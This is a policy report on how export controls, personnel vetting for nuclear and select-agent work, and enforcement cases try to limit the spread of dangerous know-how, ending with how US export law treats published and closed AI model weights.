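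Stewart proposes that the exemption for basic scientific research should end at about readiness level 4 or 5. That would give universities a clearer test than the current definition, which depends on whether the work has a "specific practical aim". But readiness can only be judged for a particular use. Comparing a project with every item on the control list would be very burdensome, so Stewart suggests considering only the intended use, or a weapons use that someone knows of or suspects. A researcher who misjudges what a partner wants could still get the wrong answer.

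### Paying weapons scientists to stay

The people with the most directly useful experience are usually current or former government weapons scientists, and Stewart recommends that states keep in touch with them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists were paid little or nothing. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a sister centre opened in Kyiv. Both paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Unlike a licence or a travel ban, this gave scientists a reason to stay at home and did not depend on anyone detecting a transfer.

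Some evidence suggests that the approach worked. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and scientists with Western grants were less likely to say so. But the survey measured willingness and did not track who left. Directing the money to the right people is also hard. A 2007 GAO review of a related US Energy Department programme found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in its sample had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

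### Where AI models fit on the lists

Export-control lists can already cover parts of an AI system, as software or technology, but only if those parts are closely enough connected to a controlled item. According to Brockmann's SIPRI analysis, software qualifies if a list names it or if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. Technology qualifies if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. The international definition of technical data includes "models" and "formulae", so it could conceivably cover algorithms, training data and finished models.

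A company building a missile guidance system might start with a standard learning algorithm, which is widely used for many purposes and would rarely meet the "required" test. The company then collects and labels thousands of images of military vehicles. Brockmann argues that a data set's purpose becomes clearer as it is prepared, so the labelled images are easier to connect to the missile than the raw ones. The trained model has the strongest connection, since its weights contain what the system has learned for this task. Brockmann adds that many arms producers prepare their own data or commission it, which makes these judgements easier.

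A general-purpose model is much harder to fit on a control list. It may help with missile design, but its developer did not design it for that purpose, and people also use it to draft letters and correct homework. Brockmann thinks that controlling all transfers of such models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Software and technology in the public domain are generally exempt. Governments differ in how they apply the design test and the public-domain exemption. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

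Brockmann recommends that governments publish guidance on both tests, say which uses of AI should trigger a licence, and consider new list entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition. Clearer lists would mostly help with specialised models. End-use controls, which already cover transfers intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, are more promising for general models. They are easiest to apply when a company sends a model to a customer it can identify. A developer who posts weights for anyone to download has no customer to ask about the intended use, and the authorities may have no particular transfer to warn about.

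## How personnel reliability and select-agent screening vet individuals

While export-control officials mostly assess transfers, vetting officials assess people, and in the strictest programmes they continue to assess each person for as long as he or she holds the job. For decades the United States has vetted people who handle nuclear weapons. Since 2003 it has also vetted everyone with access to "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as severe threats to human, animal or plant health.

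### Certifying people for nuclear duty

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons, weapons-grade material or the systems for ordering a launch. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) counted 10,603 certified personnel at the end of 2016. A separate programme, based on the standards for carrying firearms, covered another 36,464 Air Force security staff.

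Under the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a technician in a unit that modifies warheads holds a "critical" position because the job combines access to a weapon with technical knowledge of it. A crane operator who lifts the same weapon has access but not the technical knowledge, so that position is "controlled" and requires a lower clearance. A cook in the same unit needs no certification.

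The unit's commander, or another certifying official, decides whether to accept the technician. For a critical position, investigators must normally have completed a background check within the past five years, and the technician must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance. Medical staff review the technician's health records and tell the official about anything that might affect reliability. The official then reads the personnel file and interviews the technician in person. Drug testing is mandatory. Under the manual, the official makes an "overall common sense judgment", with no pass mark, using a list of considerations on both sides. For example, gambling debts are a warning sign, but debts that followed the loss of a job may be forgivable.

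Certification depends on continued observation. Supervisors must watch the technician often enough to notice a change. The technician must report personal problems, their own or a colleague's, that could affect the work. The official may consult police records, credit reports and medical files, including records of off-duty life. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, and people in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests.

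If something looks wrong, the official can suspend the technician at once, without deciding whether the problem is permanent. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it to a year. Suspected suicidal behaviour always leads to suspension until a mental-health assessment. A second official must approve permanent removal, called decertification, and the technician must receive the reasons in writing. Decertification is mandatory on some grounds, including drug dealing, any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks, and the certifying official's loss of confidence in the technician. A certifying official with serious doubts therefore does not have to prove misconduct.

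The Department of Energy, whose laboratories and plants design and build nuclear weapons, runs a parallel Human Reliability Program. The department's *Human Reliability Program* regulation aims to ensure that people with access to certain nuclear materials, explosive devices and facilities meet the highest standards of reliability and of physical and mental suitability. According to the department's Office of Inspector General in *Allegations of Mismanagement of the Human Reliability Program* (2017), entrants must hold a Q clearance, which gives access up to the Top Secret level, and pass a multi-phase certification. Supervisors, medical staff and security officials then review each person every year.

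Under an earlier version of the Department of Energy rules, when a concern arose about an employee, a manager could order the employee to take specific steps. Officials then evaluated the employee again, and the manager either reinstated them or revoked their certification. Anyone who lost certification could seek reconsideration or a hearing. Such a process can leave a person's status unresolved. A Department of Energy (2016) inspection report records an allegation that the office that transports nuclear weapons had no deadline for reinstating or removing agents whom managers had temporarily taken off duty.

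### What the removals show

The military programme has removed people by the thousand. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, gives yearly figures from 1975 to 1990, of which these are a selection:

| Year | People certified | People removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
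| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the whole period officials removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse was the most common reason, at 30 percent, followed by aberrant behaviour or other traits that suggested unreliability, at 20 percent. Abrams thinks the main cause of the fall after 1983 was the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981. Drug use across the forces dropped sharply in the same years. If that is right, testing deterred people from using drugs as well as finding those who were unreliable.

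Abrams also concluded from the 1990 figure that at least 1,900 unstable people were serving in the nuclear forces at any one time, but the figure doesn't support that conclusion. Many of the people it counted lost their certification over a poor attitude or a failed drug test, and officials had already found all of them. The people nobody reported matter most, and a count of removals doesn't show how many there are.

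Three certified men from the submarine base at Bangor, in Washington State, are examples of that group. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower there. Over the following year, one missile technician from a Bangor submarine suffocated an elderly couple, and another shot dead two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk. The Marine had behaved oddly for weeks and had talked of killing himself. People knew that the second technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin. None of this reached the officials who could have suspended the two men. The Navy reportedly found no fault with the first technician's screening.

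Nobody misused a nuclear weapon in any of these cases, but colleagues at Bangor did not speak up, and the programme relies on them to do so.

More paperwork doesn't solve that problem. According to GAO, two reviews in 2014 found that the military's reliability programmes were too complex and that frequent inspections had left units more concerned with preparing for inspectors than with whether their people were reliable. The Joint Staff has since told inspectors to spend less time on records and more on discussing scenarios with staff.

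### From the laboratory's registration to the FBI check

Select-agent vetting begins with the laboratory. A university that wants to study plague bacteria must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run together. The application lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and every person who will have access, and government staff inspect the site before they issue a certificate. At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered, according to the program's latest annual report.

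Each institution appoints a responsible official, who answers to the government for its compliance. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* page, when a new postdoctoral researcher arrives, for example, the official adds the researcher to the registration and obtains an identifying number. The researcher fills in an FBI form, the official reviews and signs it, and the form goes with two sets of fingerprints directly to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group. FBI staff then carry out the security risk assessment, an electronic records check, and the Federal Select Agent Program uses the result to grant or refuse access. Approval lasts at most three years.

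The FBI is mainly looking for a "restricted person", a term from section 175b of Title 18 of the US Code, the criminal statute that bars such people from possessing select agents. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the categories, which closely resemble the ones that bar people from buying guns. The annual report gives the reasons for the refusals in 2024:

| Category of restricted person | Refused in 2024 |
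|---|---|
| In the United States illegally | 7 |
| Convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful user of a controlled drug | 3 |
| Under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |
| "Adjudicated as a mental defective" or committed to a mental institution | 1 |
| Fugitive from justice | 0 |
| National of a state that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism (unless a US permanent resident), or acting for such a state | 0 |
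| Dishonourably discharged from the armed forces | 0 |
| Member of a terrorist organisation, or acting for one | 0 |

The government may also refuse someone whom a federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of committing a terrorist crime, being knowingly involved with a violent organisation, or being a foreign agent.

In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and at the end of the year 8,902 people had permission to work with select agents. The 18 refusals were within the usual range of 10 to 30 a year. Four people appealed and none succeeded.

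That is one refusal for every 234 approvals, about a tenth of the refusal rate in the UK's vetting of foreign students and researchers. The rate is little guide to how many applicants were dangerous. The disqualifying categories are public, so people who expect a refusal may never apply, as with deemed-export licences. A person with bad intentions but a clean record passes unless an agency already suspects them.

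### What a refused scientist may still do

Select-agent screening controls access to material and does not regulate knowledge. Under the programme's definition, people have access if they can carry, use or manipulate an agent, or can get hold of it. Reading or explaining a laboratory protocol doesn't count as access. A restricted person may enter a room where a laboratory keeps select agents if staff have secured or removed the agents and an approved colleague stays with the visitor throughout.

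Suppose a fraud conviction leads the government to withdraw approval from a microbiologist with fifteen years' experience of anthrax research. The responsible official must cut off the microbiologist's access to the agents by taking back keys, changing locks or disabling an entry card. But the microbiologist keeps the expertise, and the select-agent rules do not regulate conversations about it. The microbiologist may still lecture, publish, train students on harmless relatives of the bacterium, or advise a company by telephone. Export law might apply, however, if a listener is foreign and the technology is controlled, and it is a crime to knowingly help someone build a biological weapon.

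This arrangement protects the public only to the extent that the material is hard to get. Smallpox virus is hard to get because it no longer circulates anywhere, but other agents turn up in ordinary medical and veterinary work. American laboratories reported 1,484 identifications of select agents in 2024, many of them in samples from patients and animals. The skill to work with such naturally occurring agents may be scarcer than the agents themselves, and this screening does not restrict that skill.

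### Continuing assessment for the most dangerous agents

A records check every three years is unlikely to reveal a grievance or a mental breakdown. The government therefore asks for more vetting of people who work with "Tier 1" agents, which have the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties. These include Ebola virus, smallpox virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. At the end of 2024, 119 institutions were registered for at least one Tier 1 agent.

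These institutions must continually assess whether their staff are suitable. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* describes the required parts: a way for staff to report their own problems and those of colleagues, continued monitoring, and training in how both work. It suggests annual performance reviews, occupational-health evaluations and periodic checks of criminal records and visas. If an institution learns that someone has become a restricted person, the responsible official must end that person's access immediately and notify the government.

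The written requirements resemble those of the nuclear programme, but the employer usually has less power. A military commander can draw on the forces' own medical records and remove someone after losing confidence in them. A university has to work within employment and privacy law, and the guidance largely lets it choose its own methods. Universities and colleges hold 38 percent of the access approvals, more than any other kind of institution. All 18 refusals in 2024 came from the FBI check, so they don't show how often laboratories remove people on their own judgement.

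### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. At the time, scientists did not need an FBI check to work with anthrax bacteria. Congress then defined restricted persons in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and passed a law in 2002 that required laboratories to register and the FBI to assess their staff.

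Investigators used genetic analysis to trace the spores to a flask in the care of Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher who had worked since 1980 at the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing charges. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone, but no court tested that conclusion. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores had come from, and some of Ivins's colleagues never believed he was guilty.

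The clinicians who treated Ivins knew the most. In 2000 he told a counsellor that he had planned to poison a young woman. The counsellor later said she had alerted the police, who told her they could do nothing without the woman's full name or address. The warning does not seem to have reached the Army.

His supervisors knew less, but Ivins had disclosed psychological symptoms on the institute's medical forms, and the institute did not pursue them. In 2002 he admitted that he had tested for spores outside the containment area and cleaned up what he found without telling anyone at the time, yet he kept his access. The new FBI check made no difference, since outpatient treatment does not make someone a restricted person. The institute barred him from its high-containment laboratories only in late 2007, after FBI agents had searched his home.

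A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, led by Gregory Saathoff of the University of Virginia, later got a court's permission to study his sealed psychiatric records. Its *Report of the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel*, completed in 2010 and published in 2011, concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known of it, and that the Army could have found it in his medical records. The panel also thought the records supported the Justice Department's case against him.

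That last judgement deserves caution because the panel's members knew whom the FBI blamed before they opened the files, and strange behaviour looks much more like a warning to someone who already knows the outcome. The criticism of the vetting doesn't depend on that judgement or on whether Ivins posted the letters, because he went on working with anthrax for about seven years after describing a plan to poison someone.

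In July 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to identify the most dangerous agents and set reliability standards for the people who handle them. The resulting rules, issued in 2012, created Tier 1 and its suitability assessments. If they had existed in 2000, Ivins's colleagues would have had a formal way to raise their concerns and his employer would have had to investigate them, but his counsellor would still have had no duty to call Fort Detrick.

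### The argument over a national reliability programme

After Ivins's death, the government considered requiring a nuclear-style reliability programme at every select-agent laboratory. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, for advice. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the board recommended against a national programme because it found too little evidence that such programmes reduce the threat from insiders to justify the burden on research. It preferred that institutions hire more carefully and encourage staff to speak up, and that the government shorten the select-agent list or grade it by risk.

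The case for a national programme starts from the damage one person could do. An insider has the material, the skill and a legitimate reason to be in the room, so locks and guards are of little use. The FBI check cannot detect someone who becomes dangerous without breaking the law. It also seems odd for a country to require a medical review and an interview before someone can repair a warhead, but only a records check before someone can grow anthrax bacteria.

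However, the board feared that intrusive screening would drive good scientists out of a field that produces vaccines and treatments. People may also hide an illness if they expect to lose their jobs for getting treatment, which would leave the employer knowing less than before. Nuclear weapons are also a poor model because they exist only in a few guarded places, while many select agents occur in nature.

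The most fundamental objection is that attackers are too rare for even a very accurate test to single out. Suppose one of the 8,902 people with approval is planning an attack, and psychologists have a test, far better than any now available, that flags 90 percent of would-be attackers and wrongly flags only 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 445 innocent people, and anyone it flagged would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of being the attacker. Institutions that removed everyone flagged would lose a twentieth of their qualified staff, and investigating them all instead would require a better way to tell an attacker from the others.

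Insider attacks are so rare that no one can measure the accuracy of the screening methods actually in use. The military's removal of 66,000 people over many years does not help, since nobody knows what they would have done if they had stayed.

The board was therefore right that nobody had shown that screening predicts misuse, but prediction may be too high a standard. Nobody needed a psychological test to identify the Bangor Marine or Ivins, because each had told someone what was on his mind. A programme that gets such reports to someone who can suspend access is useful even if most of the people it suspends would never have hurt anyone, provided that suspensions are short and do not ruin careers. The 2012 rules come close to this compromise. They apply reporting and monitoring only to Tier 1 agents, and they leave most of the judgement to people who know the scientist.

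The military also guards against people its screening misses by using two-person teams for nuclear work. The Department of Defense forbids pairing two people whose background investigations are both unfinished. By the FBI's account, Ivins spent long hours alone in his laboratory at night in the weeks before the anthrax letters. A second person can guard a flask or a warhead, but can't stop experts from teaching what they know in private somewhere else.

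## What the enforcement record shows

American courts have imprisoned people for sharing controlled know-how, and regulators have penalised companies for showing it to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Such cases are rare. In fiscal 2025, BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* describes 63 of them, and courts sealed the other two. Twenty-eight of the 63 concern guns, ammunition or their parts. Only three mention data or technology, and a fourth includes software in a list of laboratory instruments. BIS also completed 53 administrative actions, one of which mentions technology. None of the 116 entries describes a deemed export.

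The know-how cases are scattered across two decades and several agencies. For each, it helps to know who was punished, for what, how the authorities found out and what remedy followed.

### A professor, two students and a drone

The best-known conviction is that of John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. Roth did part of the research for an Air Force contract held by Atmospheric Glow Technologies to steer drones with plasma (electrically charged gas) instead of moving flaps. The results counted as arms technical data, which the State Department controls. Roth gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to some of the data. In 2006 he also took project documents to China, although the university's export-control officer had warned him about the project.

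A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Prosecutors did not charge the students. On appeal, the court held that prosecutors had to show that Roth knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data were on the munitions list.

The prosecution concerned data from one contract, which existed in reports and computer files. It did not treat Roth's decades of teaching plasma physics as a crime. BIS's casebook *Don't Let This Happen to You* (2010) includes Roth in its chapter on deemed exports, alongside companies such as Maxim Integrated Products, although he broke State Department rules.

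Jonathan Soong's case also involved a file, aeronautics software that the US Army had developed. Soong worked for the Universities Space Research Association, an American research contractor, and exported the software to a Chinese university. He received 20 months in prison, according to Baker Botts' *Justice Department Declines Prosecution of U.S. Contractor for Export Control Violations*. His employer reported him and was not prosecuted.

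### Companies that taught their own staff

New Focus, a company in San Jose, discovered its deemed exports while looking into shipments of amplifiers that US customs had detained on their way to the Czech Republic, Singapore and Chile. It found that two Iranian employees and one Chinese employee had been exposed to controlled manufacturing technology without licences. The company reported itself and paid $200,000 in 2004, according to FindLaw's *Bureau of Information and Security Announces Final Penalty Guidance Rule*.

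BIS settled the same spring with Suntek Microwave, another Californian company, which had trained Chinese employees in controlled manufacturing technology. An indictment also alleged that Suntek had shown the technology to three Chinese visitors so that they could take it home. This is about as close as the deemed-export cases come to punishing the teaching of a skill, but the case also involved Suntek's export of amplifiers with military uses to China under false statements about the customer. The company paid a criminal fine of more than $339,000. BIS barred Suntek and its president, Charlie Kuan, from exporting for 20 years but suspended their civil penalties because Suntek had closed and Kuan was unemployed.

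In 2014 Intevac, another technology company, paid $115,000 after Commerce accused it of improperly releasing controlled technology to a Russian employee (Law360, *Intevac Deal Offers A Warning On 'Deemed Export' Rules*). The law firm Orrick thought the government had taken a broad view of when merely storing technical information can break the rules (*U.S. Government Penalizes Company for Alleged "Deemed Export"*, 2014). Under BIS's current definition of a release, investigators would probably need evidence that the employee had opened the files.

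Penalties under the arms rules can be much larger. In 2024 Boeing agreed to a $51 million settlement with the State Department, partly because foreign employees and contractors had received technical data without authorisation. The company had filed 24 voluntary disclosures over almost five years, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$51 Million Fine, Compliance Measures Imposed for Export Violations*. The settlement also covered exports of defence articles and breaches of licence terms, so the $51 million penalty was not only for releasing technical data.

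### Plague samples and an unreported infection

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. The FBI investigated because of fears of bioterrorism. Butler signed a statement saying he had destroyed the vials by accident, but later withdrew it. Prosecutors brought 69 charges. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts. Three concerned a parcel of plague samples that he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence. Most of the others were fraud counts over money from research contracts that he had kept from the university. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

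In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning a laboratory chamber, and the university did not tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as the law required. After a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, uncovered the infection through public-records requests in 2007, the CDC suspended all the university's work with select agents. CDC investigators then found other failings, including access by people without approval, and the university paid $1 million in 2008.

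In another, more recent case involving biological material, Indiana University sent genetically modified fruit flies to 30 institutions in 16 jurisdictions between 2017 and 2021. The flies carried a gene for part of the toxin ricin. They could not make ricin itself, but BIS also controls that part, as JD Supra's *BIS Announces Settlement Agreement* explains.

### What laboratory inspectors found in 2024

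The Federal Select Agent Program, whose inspectors may arrive unannounced, carried out 196 inspections in 2024. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but it referred one institution to investigators for poor inventories and records.

Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. One lost item was later found, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as a vial that someone had used up without updating the inventory. There were also 273 "releases", which in this programme means accidental exposures or escapes and is unrelated to the export-law term. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 190 of them, probably because hospital staff often handle a sample before they know what is in it. In all, 945 people received medical checks or treatment, and none fell ill.

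The programme reported 14 matters to the FBI, none of which involved a scientist teaching someone they should not have taught. They included the nine losses, two discoveries of agents in unregistered rooms or missing from the inventory, a trespasser, and a suspected phishing email.

These figures suggest that laboratories notice and report small discrepancies. They are weaker evidence that nobody has stolen anything, because a thief could take a trace of bacteria from a vial, culture it elsewhere and leave the vial count unchanged. The confidential reporting lines run by two government inspectors general received only one report in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015, although staff may prefer to go to their own institution first.

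### How much of the largest penalties concerned know-how

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls by selling to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. The university had been since 2015 on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need special licences to receive American goods or technology. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary used an alias for the university when selling to it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, one sales manager told colleagues to use the alias in English and the real name only in Chinese characters.

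Cadence employees installed hardware on the campus, and university staff downloaded software and design technology from the company's website. BIS valued the hardware, software and technology together at $45.3 million. Neither BIS nor the prosecutors said how much of the penalty was for hardware and how much for software or know-how. Cadence also gave technical support on site and arranged overseas training, which the university paid for. Hughes Hubbard (2025) lists both among the facts showing that Cadence had reason to know who its customer was. That account uses the training as evidence about the sales, though the training may also have been valuable to the university.

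The Applied Materials settlement of February 2026 concerned only goods. The company made 56 actual or attempted shipments of ion implanters, machines used to make chips, to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and its subsidiaries. It argued that finishing the machines in South Korea made them foreign products, but BIS disagreed. The machines were worth about $126 million, and the company paid the legal maximum of $252.5 million (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials Over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports*, 2026). BIS (2026) said the compliance staff and executives responsible no longer worked at the company.

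Other recent settlements also concerned goods. BIS imposed a $36 million penalty over a foreign company's exports to a Chinese party on the Entity List, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Teledyne FLIR paid $1 million over unlicensed exports of thermal cameras (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports*, 2026). In both cases the company had reported itself.

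The thousandfold difference between these sums is a poor measure of how much more regulators care about machines than lessons, because the legal limits also differ. The maximum civil penalty is either a fixed amount per violation, now about $374,000, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. A shipment of ion implanters has a sale price, but an employee who reads a drawing hasn't bought anything, so the fixed amount is usually the maximum in such cases. Congress has also raised the limits since New Focus settled.

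### The cases side by side

| Who | Main conduct | How it came to light | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suntek and its president, 2004 | Trained Chinese staff; exported amplifiers | BIS investigation | Criminal fine; 20-year export bans |
| New Focus, 2004 | Exposed three employees to technology; exported amplifiers | Internal inquiry after customs stopped goods | $200,000 |
| Thomas Butler, 2003–04 | Exported plague samples; contract fraud | His own report of missing vials | Two years in prison |
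| Texas A&M, 2007–08 | Failed to report an infection; unapproved access | Campaign group's records requests | Work suspended; $1 million |
| John Roth, 2008–09 | Shared arms data with students; took documents to China | University officer's concerns, then FBI investigation | Four years in prison |
| Jonathan Soong | Exported Army software | Employer's disclosure | 20 months in prison |
| Boeing, 2024 | Shared arms data with foreign staff; other export breaches | Company's disclosures | $51 million, $24 million of it suspended |
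| Cadence, 2025 | Exported hardware, software and technology | Government investigation | More than $140 million; probation |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Exported chipmaking machines | Government investigation | $252.5 million; audits |

It is only partly right to conclude from this table that enforcement reaches institutions, records and materials but seldom the knowledge in someone's head.

Criminal enforcement falls mainly on individuals rather than institutions. Individuals accounted for 60 of the 63 published convictions from fiscal 2025, and Roth and Soong both went to prison while their employers did not face charges. Most civil settlements are with companies and universities, usually for lacking a required licence.

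Records matter in almost every case, though more often as evidence than as what the law protects. Investigators could use Cadence's emails, Roth's project reports and Texas A&M's own files. Materials are even more prominent. In fiscal 2025 BIS detained 705 shipments, seized 232 and made 1,786 checks on goods after delivery. An official can visit a factory in Malaysia to see whether a machine is still there, but can't find out where an engineer's knowledge has gone in the same way.

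But there are clear exceptions. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber, helped China design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect. In 2011 a judge sentenced him to 32 years in prison. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution for selling hacking expertise to the United Arab Emirates without a licence. They also accepted a lifetime ban on US security clearances and limits on their future work. In both cases the defendants had used their expertise to work for a foreign client. Such work takes months and involves travel, payments and colleagues, so it leaves more evidence than a conversation.

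Authorities can therefore act against someone who passes on know-how in a form that can later be proved. But the remedies left Roth's students and New Focus's three employees with whatever they had learned. The career limits on the three hackers came closest to restricting what people could do with their expertise, but those limits applied to the sellers, and the buyer kept the benefit.

### Why the cases cannot measure leakage

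None of these figures include undetected transfers. Ten cases in a year might be half of all violations or 1 percent of them, and the case files would look the same. If customs officers had let New Focus's amplifiers through, its three unlicensed employees might never have come to anyone's attention.

Self-reporting skews the known cases further, probably towards careless organisations that keep good records. Companies that disclose violations tend to have lawyers, access logs and an incentive to ask for leniency. An employer that keeps no record of who reads its drawings has less to disclose, and one that is deliberately helping a foreign programme will not report itself.

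The charges can also give a misleading picture of what happened. Liming Li, one of the three people or companies in the 2025 list whose case mentions data or technology, was convicted of possessing trade secrets, although BIS describes the case as also involving an export of technology to China. By contrast, critics of the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, said that prosecutors had overstated the threat from researchers, since most of those indicted ended up facing charges of false statements or undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions, according to a 2022 GAO report. An outsider cannot tell from such a charge alone whether there was no illegal transfer or prosecutors could not prove one.

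Official estimates do not fill the gap. GAO cites a 2006 counterintelligence report in which intelligence officials judged that a significant amount of protected American technology left the country each year after being released to foreigners in the United States. That judgement is now 20 years old. GAO also studied the difficulties of enforcing deemed-export rules at universities, but the government considered much of that material too sensitive to publish. Officials did say publicly that most university research is not controlled and that foreign adversaries mainly target the uncontrolled part, so even perfect enforcement would leave that research open.

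Deterrence is just as hard to measure. There would be no prosecutions if every employer obeyed the rules out of fear, or if investigators never caught anyone. Higher penalties don't show whether the rules deter violations either. BIS's civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but Cadence alone accounted for $95 million of the 2025 total.

Checking a random sample of employers, including those nobody suspects, would provide better evidence. GAO's unadopted proposal to examine a sample of work visas would have been a step in that direction. Select-agent inspections come closer, because every registered laboratory can expect them. A clean inspection is therefore stronger evidence of compliance than the absence of a prosecution, at least for the rooms, people and stocks that inspectors can check.

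### Seven things the controls do

Licensing, transfer controls and vetting use different procedures, but between them they perform seven functions. The evidence that each one works is uneven:

| Function | Where it can be seen at work | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the holder | Licences and FBI checks attach to a named person | Cadence's customer used an alias |
| Authorise access | The select-agent programme barred 18 people in 2024 | New Focus never applied for the licences it needed |
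| Set conditions | Deemed-export licences limit what an employee may see | Boeing's settlement included breaches of licence terms |
| Monitor | Laboratory inspections and checks on delivered goods | Conversations and teaching leave few traces |
| Revoke | The CDC suspended Texas A&M's work | Nobody can take back what a person has learned |
| Punish | Roth, Soong and Gowadia went to prison | The effect on other people is unknown |
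| Deny materials | Customs detentions, seizures and locked pathogen stores | Some pathogens occur in nature, and some machines have other suppliers |

The evidence is strongest for punishing people after a provable breach and for keeping goods and pathogens out of reach. The evidence for authorising access is reasonable, since officials do refuse some applicants, but the cases show little about how many people bypass the process. Licence conditions have the least support, because for years the government seldom checked whether licence holders followed them.

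Unlike the other controls, denying materials can hinder someone who already has the know-how. A. Q. Khan took his knowledge of centrifuges to Pakistan, but he still had to buy equipment abroad, and export officials could try to stop those purchases.

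## How export law classifies model weights, and why published weights fall outside it

A company may need a licence to email an unpublished controlled drawing to a customer abroad. If the company posts the drawing on a public website, US dual-use controls usually stop applying, and the customer can download it freely. The same rule applies to open-weight models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the closed models trained with the most compute to its control list, but not published weights. It never enforced the controls on closed weights.

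### What counts as published

Under the Export Administration Regulations, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. The regulations' examples include open library collections, conferences and public websites. Submitting a manuscript, data set or algorithm to a journal also counts, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

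Weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face count as published. Meta's Llama licence forbids some uses but lets people pass the weights on, so its weights probably count too. A developer who sent weights only to approved applicants, and made them promise not to share the file, would have a much weaker claim to have published them.

A separate exclusion covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Research qualifies as fundamental if scientists ordinarily share such results widely and the team has not accepted limits on publication for commercial or national-security reasons. If a university team trains a model and plans to post the weights, for example, a Chinese doctoral student can work on the unfinished weights without a deemed-export licence. If the university then decides to keep the weights secret and sell access,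 it loses the exclusion. A company that never meant to publish its weights cannot use the exclusion. The exclusion also covers only what the research produces, so controlled know-how that a team brings to the work stays controlled. The officials at NIST had not realised this last point.

One argument for these exclusions is that science depends on open exchange. In a 1985 directive, President Reagan kept the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and told agencies to classify work that needed secrecy. The Bureau of Industry and Security made a more practical argument in *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), when it released some free encryption programs from control. It reasoned that anyone can download public software, so removing it from the regulations would make no difference to export policy.

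The practical argument holds for a file that is already public. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision to publish unregulated, because a licence requirement could delay or prevent the first posting, though it could not recall copies afterwards. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

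### The entry for closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the control list. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS classed weights as a kind of information rather than as software, which has the letter D. The entry covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

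BIS chose to control the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish a model's architecture, or a rival can work it out, but producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. BIS also worried that a thief could easily copy the weights and strip out their safeguards.

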